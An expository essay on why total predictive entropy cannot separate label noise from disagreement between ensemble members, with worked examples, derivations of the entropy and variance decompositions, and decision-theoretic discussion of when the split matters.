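# Why total uncertainty alone cannot characterise a model's predictions

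## Predictive entropy, label noise and model disagreement

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, and most modern classifiers assign a probability to each class. Practitioners often train several classifiers on the same task, average their probabilities, and summarise how uncertain the result is with one number, the entropy of the average. This number, usually called predictive entropy or total uncertainty, measures how unpredictable the label is but not why it is unpredictable.

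Suppose several models are trained to tell cats from dogs. One photograph is so blurred that every model gives each animal a probability of 0.5. Another is sharp but shows a breed missing from the training data, and half the models give "dog" a probability of 1 while the other half give "cat" a probability of 1. The models' average prediction is 50/50 for both photographs, so the total uncertainty is the same. Gal (2016), in *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, used much the same pair of cases to distinguish an uncertain prediction from an uncertain model. The difference doesn't matter to someone who must name one animal immediately, but it may matter a great deal to someone who can pay for another label or pass the picture to an expert. Researchers dispute how to measure the difference.

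### Members and their average

For each input, a classifier produces a class-probability vector, which contains one non-negative number per class and sums to 1. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, point out that a single network, trained once, gives only one such vector and no indication of how far to trust it. They give the example of a weather forecaster, who can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or can put it at 20% with too little data to support the figure. In the second case, a single probability vector would record the 20% but not the forecaster's doubt about it.

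Expressing that doubt requires several vectors for the same input. Each model that supplies one is called a member, and members come from three main sources. The simplest is an ensemble, in which the same kind of network is trained several times from different random starting weights. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, give five as the common number of networks, with diminishing returns after that, and every extra network requires a full training run. The second source, which takes less computation, is dropout, a training technique that switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each step. Gal proposed leaving dropout on at prediction time and running the same input through the network many times. Each pass switches off different units, so it yields a different vector and counts as a member. The third source is Bayesian.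 The training data determine a posterior, a probability distribution over all possible settings of the network's weights, and every draw from it is a member. Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a large network, so in practice the draws come from an approximation. On Gal's account, dropout passes are one such approximation.

The arithmetic below is the same for all three, however good or bad the members are. It also applies to the idealised case of infinitely many members, where a second-order distribution (a probability distribution over possible probability vectors) replaces the finite list. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, regard an ensemble of five or ten networks as a rather coarse sample from this distribution.

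Write $p_m(c)$ for the probability that member $m$ gives to class $c$, and let there be $M$ members. The predictive distribution is their average, class by class:

$$\bar p(c) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(c)$$

The average here is over probabilities. Some systems instead average the raw scores that a network computes just before converting them to probabilities. This breaks the identity derived below and, as Gillis and Trappenberg note, shifts the resulting confidence.

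Entropy comes from Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. For a probability vector $p$ it is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

where a class with probability zero contributes nothing. Shannon set three requirements for a measure of uncertainty. It should vary continuously with the probabilities, it should grow with the number of equally likely outcomes, and it should give a consistent total when someone breaks one choice into two successive ones. Only this formula satisfies all three, up to a constant that sets the unit. Entropy is zero exactly when one class has probability 1, and it reaches its maximum, $\ln C$ for $C$ classes, when all classes are equally probable.

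Natural logarithms give entropy in nats, the unit of every figure from here on. A fair coin toss has 0.693 nats, which is 1 bit in the base-2 convention that much of the literature prefers. The ceiling is 2.303 nats for ten classes and 6.908 for a thousand. (Gal's worked cases put the entropy of an even split at 0.5. That is the right value for the variation ratio, another measure in the same passage, but the entropy formula gives 0.693.)

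### Noise in the labels and lack of knowledge

The two photographs illustrate the distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome itself, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing something that one could, in principle, find out. The distinction is older than machine learning. Hüllermeier and Waegeman explain it with a coin and a dictionary. Before a fair toss, heads and tails are equally likely, and no amount of study will change that. A person who knows no Swahili may also be split 50/50 on whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but can resolve that uncertainty by looking the word up in a dictionary.

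In classification, aleatoric uncertainty is label noise, which means that inputs the model cannot distinguish have different labels. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, and more training data should reduce it.

The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than in the coin example, because what counts as irreducible depends on what one holds fixed. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when the data contain one feature and separate cleanly when a second is added, so what looked like noise was reducible. Similarly, a second photograph of the same animal would probably resolve the uncertainty left by the blurred one. Gillis and Trappenberg treat the split as a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either kind depending on the features and the family of models. A workable definition of aleatoric uncertainty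 is whatever uncertainty would remain after unlimited further examples of the same kind, with the same features and the same type of model.

### Splitting the total

Total uncertainty divides exactly into two parts, and the derivation takes three steps. Start from the entropy of the predictive distribution and replace the first $\bar p(c)$ by its definition as an average:

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_c \bar p(c)\ln \bar p(c) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sum_c p_m(c)\,\ln \bar p(c)$$

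Next, rewrite the logarithm so that each member's own probability appears in it:

$$\ln \bar p(c) = \ln p_m(c) - \ln\frac{p_m(c)}{\bar p(c)}$$

Substituting this and collecting terms gives

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m) \;+\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_c p_m(c)\,\ln\frac{p_m(c)}{\bar p(c)}$$

The first term is the average entropy of the members, the usual estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. The inner sum in the second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of member $m$ from the average, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. So the second term is the members' average divergence from their own mean. Its usual name is mutual information, and it is the usual measure of disagreement. (For a finite ensemble it also goes by the name Jensen-Shannon divergence.)

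We can check the algebra with a small example. Suppose one member gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5. The average is 0.7, which has an entropy of 0.611 nats. The members' own entropies are 0.325 and 0.693, which average 0.509, and subtracting this from 0.611 leaves 0.102. The members' divergences from the mean are 0.116 and 0.087, which also average 0.102.

A Kullback-Leibler divergence is never negative. This follows from the inequality $\ln x \le x - 1$, which holds with equality only at $x = 1$. Apply it to the ratio $\bar p(c)/p_m(c)$, summing over the classes to which member $m$ gives any probability:

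$$-\sum_c p_m(c)\ln\frac{p_m(c)}{\bar p(c)} = \sum_c p_m(c)\ln\frac{\bar p(c)}{p_m(c)} \;\le\; \sum_c \bar p(c) - \sum_c p_m(c) \;\le\; 0$$

Equality requires $p_m(c) = \bar p(c)$ for every class, so the mutual information is zero only when all members give the same probabilities. The average $\bar p(c)$ is at least $p_m(c)/M$, so no ratio inside the logarithm exceeds $M$, and the mutual information is at most $\ln M$ however many classes there are. Five members reach this maximum, 1.609 nats, when each is certain of a different class.

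A guessing game explains the name "mutual information". Suppose we pick a member at random and draw a label from its probability vector. A player who doesn't know which member was picked has uncertainty $H(\bar p)$ about the label. For a player who does know, the average uncertainty is the mean of the members' entropies. Mutual information is the difference between the two. It is never negative, because Shannon proved that knowing one quantity never raises the average uncertainty about another. It is also symmetric, so it equals the average amount that seeing the label reveals about which member was picked. With the blurred photograph, the label reveals nothing about the member, because every member gave that label the same probability. With the unfamiliar breed, the label rules out half the members.

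Total uncertainty, the left-hand side of the identity, depends on the members only through their average, $\bar p$. If one member's probability for "dog" rises by 0.1 and another's falls by 0.1, the total doesn't change, though the split between the two terms on the right can. The two photographs get the same score because their average predictions are the same.

Wimmer and colleagues state the same thing for second-order distributions and find the consequences odd. A belief spread evenly over every possible probability of "dog", which many people take to represent complete ignorance, gets the same total uncertainty as a belief that the probability is equally likely to be exactly 0 or exactly 1. They grant that one could call the uncertainty about the label equal in the two cases. That seems right, because the entropy of the average correctly measures how unpredictable the next label is.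 People go wrong when they use it to infer why the label is unpredictable.

### From experimental design to neural networks

The identity is textbook information theory. Its use in deciding what to observe goes back to 1956, when the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed choosing experiments by how much Shannon information they were expected to yield about an unknown parameter. The review *Optimal experimental design* (2024) shows that this expected gain equals the mutual information between the parameter and the observation. According to the review, Lindley did not derive the criterion from decision theory, and Bernardo gave it a decision-theoretic justification only in 1979. Statisticians nonetheless adopted it widely. *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010) lists prior distributions, likelihood models and optimal designs among its applications.

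Maximum entropy sampling selects the observation with the highest total entropy and ignores the noise term. This is harmless in a regression problem where the noise is equally strong everywhere, because the ignored term is constant and does not change the ranking of candidates. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) explains why the method fails in classification. There the noise varies from input to input, so a rule that uses only the total can keep requesting labels near the boundary between classes or in noisy regions, where the model may learn very little from another label.

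Houlsby and colleagues' contribution was largely to rearrange Lindley's criterion, which originally compared the entropy of the parameters before and after a new label. That comparison is awkward for a flexible model because the parameter space may be infinite-dimensional, and the posterior has to be updated for every possible label of every candidate input. They used the symmetry of mutual information to work with the entropy of labels instead. This needs only the current posterior, and with two classes every entropy in the calculation is that of a biased coin. The resulting rule, which they named Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD), selects inputs to label where the average prediction is uncertain but individual parameter settings give confident predictions.

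Gal applied the formula to deep networks five years later, using dropout passes in place of exact posterior draws. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) called the three terms of the identity total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, names that are now standard. The paper deals with regression, where the outcome is continuous, and also gives a version that uses variance instead of entropy. Gillis and Trappenberg describe the split as standard in active learning, in deciding when a model should abstain, and in detecting inputs unlike the training data.

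Wimmer and colleagues observe that Houlsby and colleagues, like Lindley, used mutual information to choose data that would reduce uncertainty about the parameters. Later authors interpreted it as the part of the uncertainty about the label that is due to ignorance, and critics dispute this second interpretation.

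## Predictions with the same entropy and different disagreement

The main argument for reporting disagreement alongside total uncertainty is that the same total can include no disagreement or consist entirely of disagreement. The argument relies only on the identity that splits the total into average entropy and mutual information, and does not require a theory of what mutual information measures.

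### Shared doubt and contradiction

In Gal's version of the two photographs, the members are repeated dropout passes over one picture. Either every pass gives (0.5, 0.5), or half the passes give (1, 0) and half give (0, 1). Total uncertainty is 0.693 nats in both cases. A pass that gives (0.5, 0.5) has an entropy of 0.693, so when every pass gives that prediction, the mutual information is 0.693 − 0.693 = 0, the minimum. A pass that gives (1, 0) or (0, 1) has an entropy of zero, so when the passes split between those two predictions, the mutual information is 0.693 − 0 = 0.693, the maximum for two classes.

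Corbière (2022), in *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving*, gives a version with three classes. Either every member outputs (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), or a third of the members put all their probability on each class. The average is uniform both times, and the total is

$$-3\times\tfrac13\ln\tfrac13=\ln 3=1.099 \text{ nats}$$

Uniform members have an entropy of 1.099 each, which leaves a mutual information of zero. Members that are certain of their predictions have an entropy of zero, which leaves a mutual information of 1.099. The thesis swaps the two mutual information values, giving 1.09 to the members that agree and 0 to the ones that contradict one another. This must be a mistake, because the same passage describes the contradictory sample as the one with large epistemic uncertainty.

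The contrast works for any number of classes. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) compares an ensemble whose members all predict the uniform vector with one whose members are divided equally among the classes, each assigning probability 1 to its own class. With ten classes, the total uncertainty is 2.303 nats in both cases. The paper likens the first case to several doctors who each say they are too uncertain to make a diagnosis, and the second to doctors who give highly contradictory diagnoses. A patient told only that the panel favours no diagnosis could not tell which of these had happened.

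### Five members with an average of 0.6

Members rarely sit at these extremes, so consider five that give "dog" an average probability of 0.6. The total is

$$-0.6\ln 0.6-0.4\ln 0.4=0.306+0.367=0.673 \text{ nats}$$

All five may give 0.6, three may give 0.9 and two 0.15, or three may give 1 and two 0. The mean is 0.6 in each case. In the second, for example, it is (3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.15)/5 = 0.6.

In the middle ensemble, each of the three members at 0.9 has an entropy of 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325, and each of the two at 0.15 has 0.285 + 0.138 = 0.423. Their average is (3 × 0.325 + 2 × 0.423)/5 = 0.364, so disagreement accounts for the remaining 0.673 − 0.364 = 0.309 of the total entropy.

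| Members' probabilities for "dog" | Total uncertainty | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 0.6 | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0 |
| Three at 0.9, two at 0.15 | 0.673 | 0.364 | 0.309 |
| Three at 1, two at 0 | 0.673 | 0 | 0.673 |

All three rows belong to one family. Start with every member at 0.6, then move three of them a fraction $t$ of the way towards 1 and the other two the same fraction of the way towards 0. The first three are now at $0.6+0.4t$ and the other two at $0.6-0.6t$, and the average stays put:

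$$\frac{3(0.6+0.4t)+2(0.6-0.6t)}{5}=\frac{3+1.2t-1.2t}{5}=0.6$$

The rows of the table are $t=0$, $t=0.75$ and $t=1$. Mutual information changes continuously with $t$ and runs from 0 to 0.673, so every split of the total occurs somewhere along the way. The same construction works for any average over any number of classes. Assign each class a share of the members equal to its average probability, and move each member towards certainty in its own class. (A small ensemble can do this only when those shares come out as whole numbers of members.)

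A high total therefore doesn't show how much of the uncertainty is disagreement. A low total does limit the disagreement, because average entropy is never negative and so mutual information cannot exceed the total. An input with a total of 0.05 nats can have at most 0.05 nats of disagreement. *Looking at the posterior* (Linander, Balabanov and colleagues, 2022) draws this bound as a diagonal line across its plots. The range of possible disagreement is widest for the uncertain inputs, which are the ones people worry about.

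The total also does not reflect what counts as a member. Suppose someone trains two networks and runs each of them twice with dropout, and each network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 on one pass and 0.3 on the other. The four probabilities average 0.6, so the total is again 0.673. If each pass counts as a member, the average entropy is (0.325 + 0.611)/2 = 0.468 and the mutual information is 0.205. If one first averages each network's two passes, the two resulting members both give 0.6 and the mutual information is zero. In a working method, *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) averages one collection of predictions in three different ways and notes that total uncertainty is the same for all three. Because mutual information depends on how the members are defined, a figure for disagreement means little without that definition.

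### Top probability and the variation ratio

The most common alternative to entropy is the top probability, the largest entry of the predictive distribution. It doesn't distinguish the rows of the table either, since it is 0.6 in all of them. *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) classes both as measures of total uncertainty.

Gal also considers the variation ratio. He draws one label at random from the probability vector of each pass, finds the most frequent label, and subtracts its share from 1. The ratio doesn't register disagreement, even though it uses the passes one at a time. If all five members give "dog" a probability of 0.6, 60% of the drawn labels are "dog" in the long run. With three members at 0.9 and two at 0.15, the share is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.60. With three at 1 and two at 0, it is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60. The variation ratio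 is therefore 0.4 in all three cases, and Gal shows that it approximates 1 minus the top averaged probability. Any other quantity that depends on the members only through their average will also fail to register disagreement.

Corbière uses the same name for a different calculation, in which each member casts one vote for its most probable class. The votes carry information that the average lacks. The unanimous ensemble now scores 0, and the other two score 0.4 because three members of each vote "dog" and two vote "cat". But votes cannot separate the second row of the table from the third, although one has more than twice the mutual information of the other. They can also miss disagreement entirely. Four members at 0.51 and one at 0.96 also average 0.6, and all five vote "dog", so the ratio is 0 while the mutual information is 0.085 nats. Votes can also overstate disagreement, as when two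 members at 0.49 and 0.51 vote for different classes although their predictions are nearly identical.

### A coin of unknown bias

The examples so far show the two quantities at a single point in time. A coin example shows how they change as data accumulate, and because its posterior is exact, the result cannot be due to a bad approximation.

Let $\theta$ be the unknown probability of heads. Beliefs about $\theta$ can be conveniently represented by a Beta distribution, the two-class case of the Dirichlet distribution, which has two positive parameters $a$ and $b$ and mean $a/(a+b)$. Beta(1, 1) spreads belief evenly over all values of $\theta$ from 0 to 1. Updating on observed flips adds the number of heads to $a$ and the number of tails to $b$, as *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) sets out for the general case. Beta(1, 1) therefore becomes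 Beta(10, 10) after nine heads and nine tails, and Beta(100, 100) after 99 of each. Each possible value of $\theta$ is treated as a member, so there are infinitely many members.

Under any Beta($n$, $n$) belief the average is 0.5, so the total is 0.693 nats. For the split, *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) derives a closed form that covers all Dirichlet beliefs. With two equal whole-number parameters it reduces to

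$$I=\ln 2-\left(\frac{1}{n+1}+\frac{1}{n+2}+\dots+\frac{1}{2n}\right)$$

where the bracket is the average entropy. For $n=1$ the bracket contains the single term 1/2, and the mutual information is 0.693 − 0.500 = 0.193. For $n=10$ it runs from 1/11 to 1/20 and comes to 0.669.

| Belief about the bias | Tosses seen | Total uncertainty | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | none | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
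| Beta(10, 10) | 9 heads, 9 tails | 0.693 | 0.669 | 0.024 |
| Beta(100, 100) | 99 heads, 99 tails | 0.693 | 0.691 | 0.0025 |

Over 198 tosses the standard deviation of the belief shrinks from 0.289 to 0.035. The observer has learned that the coin is fair, or very nearly so, and the total has not moved. Someone who tracked only the total would conclude that the tosses had taught the observer nothing. (A bet on the next toss alone should indeed be the same under all three beliefs; bets on several tosses of the same coin should not.)

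Total uncertainty can rise even as the observer learns more. After a first toss that lands heads, the belief is Beta(2, 1), the average is 2/3 and the total falls to 0.637. If the second toss lands tails, the belief becomes Beta(2, 2) and the total rises back to 0.693. Mutual information falls after both tosses, from 0.193 to 0.137 to 0.110.

For large $n$ the formula is close to $1/(4n)$, which gives 0.025 and 0.0025 for the last two rows. Doubling the number of tosses therefore roughly halves the disagreement. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) proves more generally that, in large samples, mutual information shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of observations, and that its leading term is the variance of the predicted probability divided by the true probability. When this term is summed over two classes, a given variance counts about 25 times as much when the true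 probability is 0.01 as when it is 0.5. The intuition in the paper is that an uncertain prediction about a nearly certain outcome has a lot of room to improve.

Malinin and Gales use the same contrast to explain what an ordinary classifier leaves out. One can regard the output of a standard network as the average of a Dirichlet belief over three or more classes. Multiplying all the Dirichlet parameters by 100 makes the belief much sharper but doesn't change its average, and ordinary training depends only on the average. With three classes, parameters of (1, 1, 1) and (100, 100, 100) both give an average of one third for each class and a total uncertainty of 1.099 nats. The mutual information is 0.265 nats under the first belief and 0.003 nats under the second.

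### Continuous outcomes

In regression, variance usually takes the place of entropy. Depeweg and colleagues split it with the law of total variance, and *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) writes out the proof for members that each predict a bell curve with mean $\mu_m$ and variance $\sigma_m^2$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m\sigma_m^2}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

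Suppose an ensemble forecasts tomorrow's noon temperature in two towns. For the first town, every member predicts 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 5, so the noise variance is 25, the variance between the members' means is 0, and the total is 25. For the second, half the members predict 16 degrees and half predict 24, each with a standard deviation of 3. The noise variance is 9, and each mean lies 4 degrees from the overall mean of 20, which adds 16 and again gives a total of 25. Both forecasts can therefore be summarised as 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 5, even though the members disagree only about the second town.

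A plot of the whole predictive distribution would show a difference, since the second town's curve has two humps. It wouldn't show whether the humps came from disagreement between members. If every member predicted the same two-humped curve, perhaps because a weather front will arrive either before noon or after it, the predictive distribution would be identical at every point, but all 25 units of variance would be noise.

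Total uncertainty loses little information when the noise is constant, for the same reason that maximum entropy sampling is harmless in that case. The FDN experiments assume the same noise variance for all inputs, and Gal's regression formula likewise adds a fixed noise term to the variance across the forward passes.

The variance split also works for a two-class label if we code "dog" as 1 and "cat" as 0. *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (2020) gives the formula, following Kwon and colleagues. A label with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, so all three five-member ensembles, whose average prediction is 0.6, have a total variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. This is all noise when all five members predict 0.6, and all disagreement when three predict 1 and two predict 0. When three predict 0.9 and two predict 0.15, the noise term is (3 × 0.09 + 2 × 0.1275)/5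 = 0.105, and the disagreement term is (3 × 0.3² + 2 × 0.45²)/5 = 0.135. Disagreement therefore makes up 56% of the total by variance and 46% by entropy. The two measures put the three ensembles in the same order, but the fraction of uncertainty that counts as epistemic depends on which measure we use.

Variance can also miss disagreement, because its disagreement term compares only the members' means. If half the members predict a bell curve around 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 4, and the other half predict either exactly 16 or exactly 24 with equal chances, both groups have a mean of 20 and a variance of 16. The disagreement term is then zero, although the two groups predict quite different distributions of temperature. Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris (2026) make this objection in *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* and test it on a simulated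 chain of particles that can each settle in one of two wells. They compared several rules for choosing which simulations to run, up to 1,100 labels. Choosing by a lower bound on mutual information gave a test loss of 71, against 122 for choosing by the variance of the means and 518 for choosing at random (lower is better). The result shows that missing this kind of disagreement can lead to a worse model, but they designed the simulation to have this two-well structure, so the size of the gap is no guide to ordinary regression problems.

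### The same total and the same mutual information

Mutual information is positive whenever the members' predictions differ, but it is still one number. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) argues that neither predictive entropy nor mutual information shows which classes the model is uncertain between. This matters in a medical grading task, where confusing grade 0 with grade 1 may be harmless but confusing it with grade 3 may be dangerous.

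Two ensembles can have the same average prediction and the same amount of disagreement, but disagree about different things. Suppose a disease has four grades of severity, numbered 0 to 3. In one ensemble, half the members split their probability equally between grades 0 and 1, and half between grades 2 and 3. In another, half split it equally between grades 0 and 2, and half between grades 1 and 3. Both averages are uniform, so both ensembles have a total uncertainty of $\ln 4 = 1.386$ nats. Every member has an entropy of 0.693 nats, so both ensembles have a mutual information of 0.693 nats. But members of the first ensemble disagree about whether the disease is mild or severe, and if more data settled that, only a choice between neighbouring grades would remain. In the second, settling the disagreement would still leave a choice between grades two steps apart. *Not Just How Much, But Where*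 proposes breaking disagreement down by class. That seems sensible where some confusions are much more serious than others, though it refines the case for splitting total uncertainty and is not an objection to it.

### Equal totals in trained networks

Constructed ensembles prove that the total can hide the split. Whether trained networks produce such cases is an empirical matter, and Linander and colleagues offer some evidence that they do. They trained ensembles of three types of network (fully connected, convolutional and attention-based) on handwritten digits and on small greyscale photographs, then corrupted the test images with random white or black pixels. On digits with 9% of the pixels turned white, two of the ensembles had almost the same average total and very different splits:

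| Ensemble | Total uncertainty | Mutual information | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.67 | 0.25 | 73% |
| Attention-based | 0.69 | 0.44 | 58% |

The table's values are averages over many images, with a wide spread around each, and the networks differ in more than their disagreement, so the table doesn't establish that disagreement caused the lower accuracy. Comparisons within one type of network are more informative. Linander and colleagues plotted accuracy against total uncertainty and mutual information together. For the attention-based networks on photographs, accuracy rose as mutual information fell, but at a fixed level of mutual information, the total was only weakly related to accuracy. For the fully connected networks on the same photographs, accuracy varied mainly with the total. They conclude that neither number suffices alone, and that the relation has to be calibrated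 for each architecture and dataset. This supports reporting both numbers, but not a universal rule that inputs with high mutual information are the ones to distrust.

Malinin and Gales examined where in the input space total uncertainty is misleading. They generated points from three classes, each a round cloud, and trained a small Prior Network, a model they designed to output the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution over class probabilities instead of a single probability vector. When the clouds lay well apart, the entropy of the average prediction was low among the training data and high elsewhere, so it identified unfamiliar inputs. When the clouds overlapped, entropy was high both where the classes mixed and far from all the data. A measure of the Dirichlet distribution's spread stayed low across the training region and rose only outside it. Training contributed to this result, because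 it included examples from outside the region with a flat Dirichlet distribution as the target. Entropy's failure doesn't depend on those examples, because high entropy is the correct output in both places and so cannot distinguish them.

The distinction matters because more training examples should reduce only epistemic uncertainty. Heiss and colleagues add that measuring more features of each example should reduce aleatoric uncertainty on average but will typically increase epistemic uncertainty, since there is more to learn. They give the example of a model that predicts from price and floor area whether a house will sell within a month. Adding the location would explain much of the variation between similar houses, while adding more sales records would not. Someone deciding whether to spend a budget on more sales records or on more detail about each sale cannot use total uncertainty alone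 to choose.

They also checked part of this on six text-classification datasets, by comparing ensembles trained on reduced and full versions of each. With more training data, estimated epistemic uncertainty fell on all six datasets for the larger of two ensemble sizes and on five for the smaller. Estimated aleatoric uncertainty went up on some datasets and down on others, and rose slightly more than it fell. The coin behaves similarly. Its average entropy climbs from 0.500 to 0.691 as the number of tosses grows, because an early estimate of the noise is itself uncertain. Heiss and colleagues warn that both estimates look noisy and are hard to compare across datasets, and they call their experiments on this point too limited.

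The main result of Heiss and colleagues concerns correcting over- or underconfident predictions. The usual method, temperature scaling, flattens or sharpens the averaged prediction by one constant chosen on held-out data, so it treats any two inputs with the same average identically. If an ensemble overstates label noise and understates disagreement, no single constant can correct both errors. Their method uses two constants, one that flattens or sharpens each member's prediction and one that pushes the members' raw scores apart or pulls them together before averaging. The second constant has no effect on an input where the members already agree. With this method, ensembles of five networks could match or beat temperature-scaled ensembles of up to fifty on held-out log-likelihood, so in their experiments, using the information that averaging discards improved the averaged prediction.

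## Whether disagreement matters for a single decision

Many Bayesian statisticians would say that none of the examples so far changes what anyone should do. A short proof shows that a person who must act now, once, and with known losses needs no information about the members beyond their average prediction.

### One choice with known losses

Let $\ell(a,c)$ be the loss from taking action $a$ when the true class is $c$. If member $m$ has the right probabilities, the expected loss of $a$ is $\sum_c p_m(c)\,\ell(a,c)$. Nobody knows which member is right, so we average this over the members and then exchange the order of the two sums:

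$$\frac1M\sum_m\sum_c p_m(c)\,\ell(a,c)=\sum_c\Big(\frac1M\sum_m p_m(c)\Big)\ell(a,c)=\sum_c\bar p(c)\,\ell(a,c)$$

The members appear on the right-hand side only through their average, so two ensembles with the same average give every action the same expected loss, and the same action is best under both. Keller, Parent and Pasanisi (2010) make the same exchange with integrals in *On the Role of Decision Theory in Uncertainty Analysis*, for engineers who estimate quantities such as the probability that a component fails.

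Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, give the realistic example of John, a 70-year-old smoker with high cholesterol who looks up his ten-year risk of heart disease on five websites. The answers are 25%, 27%, 25%, 53% and 50%, which average 36%. Suppose that a preventive treatment would certainly stop the disease, and take two invented losses: 3 units for the treatment, covering money and side effects, and 10 for untreated disease. Waiting then has an expected loss of 2.5, 2.7, 2.5, 5.3 or 5.0, depending on the website. The average is 3.6, which is more than the treatment's loss of 3, so John should take the treatment.

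If all five websites had put the risk at 36%, the expected loss from waiting would have been 3.6, and John should still take the treatment. The same is true if 36 out of a hundred websites put the risk at 100% and the other 64 put it at 0%. Considering the websites one by one can lead him to a worse decision. Three of the five real websites put the risk below 30%, where waiting has the lower expected loss, so if he followed the majority, he would wait and accept an expected loss of 3.6 instead of 3.

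The theorem takes the weights on the members as given, but changing them can change the decision. The Mayo Clinic and the American Heart Association give identical figures for John, and also for his partner Lisa, so they may well use the same formula. Counting them as one source raises John's average to 38.75%. If the treatment cost 3.7, whether he took it would depend on that choice of weights.

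Wide disagreement is sometimes a sign that the average is unreliable. The remedy is then to correct the average, as the two-constant method of Heiss and colleagues does, and the theorem still applies to the corrected average.

A more serious limit is that the average prediction is enough only when the loss depends on the outcome, not on the unknown probability itself. Keller and colleagues describe a light-bulb factory that will release, discount or scrap its production depending on the share of bulbs that last long enough. Suppose such a factory pays a penalty of 10 if its true rate of faulty bulbs exceeds 5%. If five members all put the rate at 4%, the expected penalty is zero. If four put it at 2% and one at 12%, the average is still 4%, but there is a one-in-five chance of the penalty, so the expected penalty is 2. The average would be enough for a bet on a single bulb, because that loss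 depends only on whether the bulb is faulty.

### Refusing to answer at a fixed cost

Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept that when an agent has to decide, the source of its uncertainty "might actually be irrelevant". They add that an agent can often refuse or delay a decision, and cite Chow's 1970 work on classifiers with a reject option. But being able to refuse does not by itself make disagreement relevant.

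Suppose a wrong label costs 1, a right label costs nothing, and refusing costs $r$ whatever the true class. The best label is the most probable one, and its expected loss is $1-\max_c\bar p(c)$. Refusing is therefore better exactly when

$$\max_c\bar p(c)<1-r$$

This is Chow's rule, and it uses only the average prediction because refusal is another action with a known loss. The three five-member ensembles that gave "dog" an average probability of 0.6 all have an expected error of 0.4. For all three, the rule refuses if the loss from refusing is 0.3 and answers "dog" if it is 0.45. With two classes, the top probability is never below 0.5, so the expected error is never above 0.5, and the rule never refuses when the loss from refusing is greater than that.

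Disagreement matters when the loss from refusing varies between inputs and disagreement helps to predict it. For example, an expert who takes over the refused cases may recognise the unfamiliar breed but can do little with the blurred photograph. For someone who can delay the decision, disagreement matters only if they can learn something in the meantime.

### Uncertainty as the expected loss of the best action

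Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, take the decision as the starting point for measuring uncertainty at all. Following earlier work by DeGroot and Dawid, they define the uncertainty of a prediction $p$ as the expected loss of the best action under it:

$$h(p)=\min_a\sum_c p(c)\,\ell(a,c)$$

The loss then determines which measure to use, so two people making different decisions may need different measures.

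Entropy is the right measure under log loss. Here the action is to announce a probability vector $q$, and the loss is $-\ln q(c)$ when class $c$ occurs. The expected loss is

$$-\sum_c p(c)\ln q(c)=H(p)+\sum_c p(c)\ln\frac{p(c)}{q(c)}$$

The last term is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when $q=p$ and positive otherwise. The best action is therefore to announce $p$, and its expected loss is the entropy of $p$. Variance is the right measure under squared loss. If the outcome is a number with mean $\mu$, announcing $a$ has an expected loss of the variance plus $(a-\mu)^2$, so the best action is to announce the mean, and its expected loss is the variance. For someone who must name a class and loses 1 if wrong, $h(p)$ is the error rate of the best guess, $1-\max_c p(c)$. For John, $h(p)$ is the smaller of 3 and ten times his risk.

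This gives entropy a proper justification, but only for a forecaster whose score is the logarithm of the probability announced. Most users of a classifier have some other loss, and for them entropy can be misleading. Compare two predictions over three classes:

| Prediction | Entropy (nats) | Error rate of the best guess |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.693 | 50% |
| (0.773, 0.1135, 0.1135) | 0.693 | 23% |
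| (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) | 0.819 | 30% |

The top two rows have the same entropy, but the best guess is wrong more than twice as often in the top row as in the middle one. If refusing incurs a loss of 0.3, a system following Chow's rule refuses in the top row and answers in the middle one, which no threshold on entropy can do. The bottom row has the highest entropy of the three, so a system that refused the highest-entropy inputs first would refuse it before the coin toss in the top row, even though the best guess is much less likely to be wrong in the bottom row.

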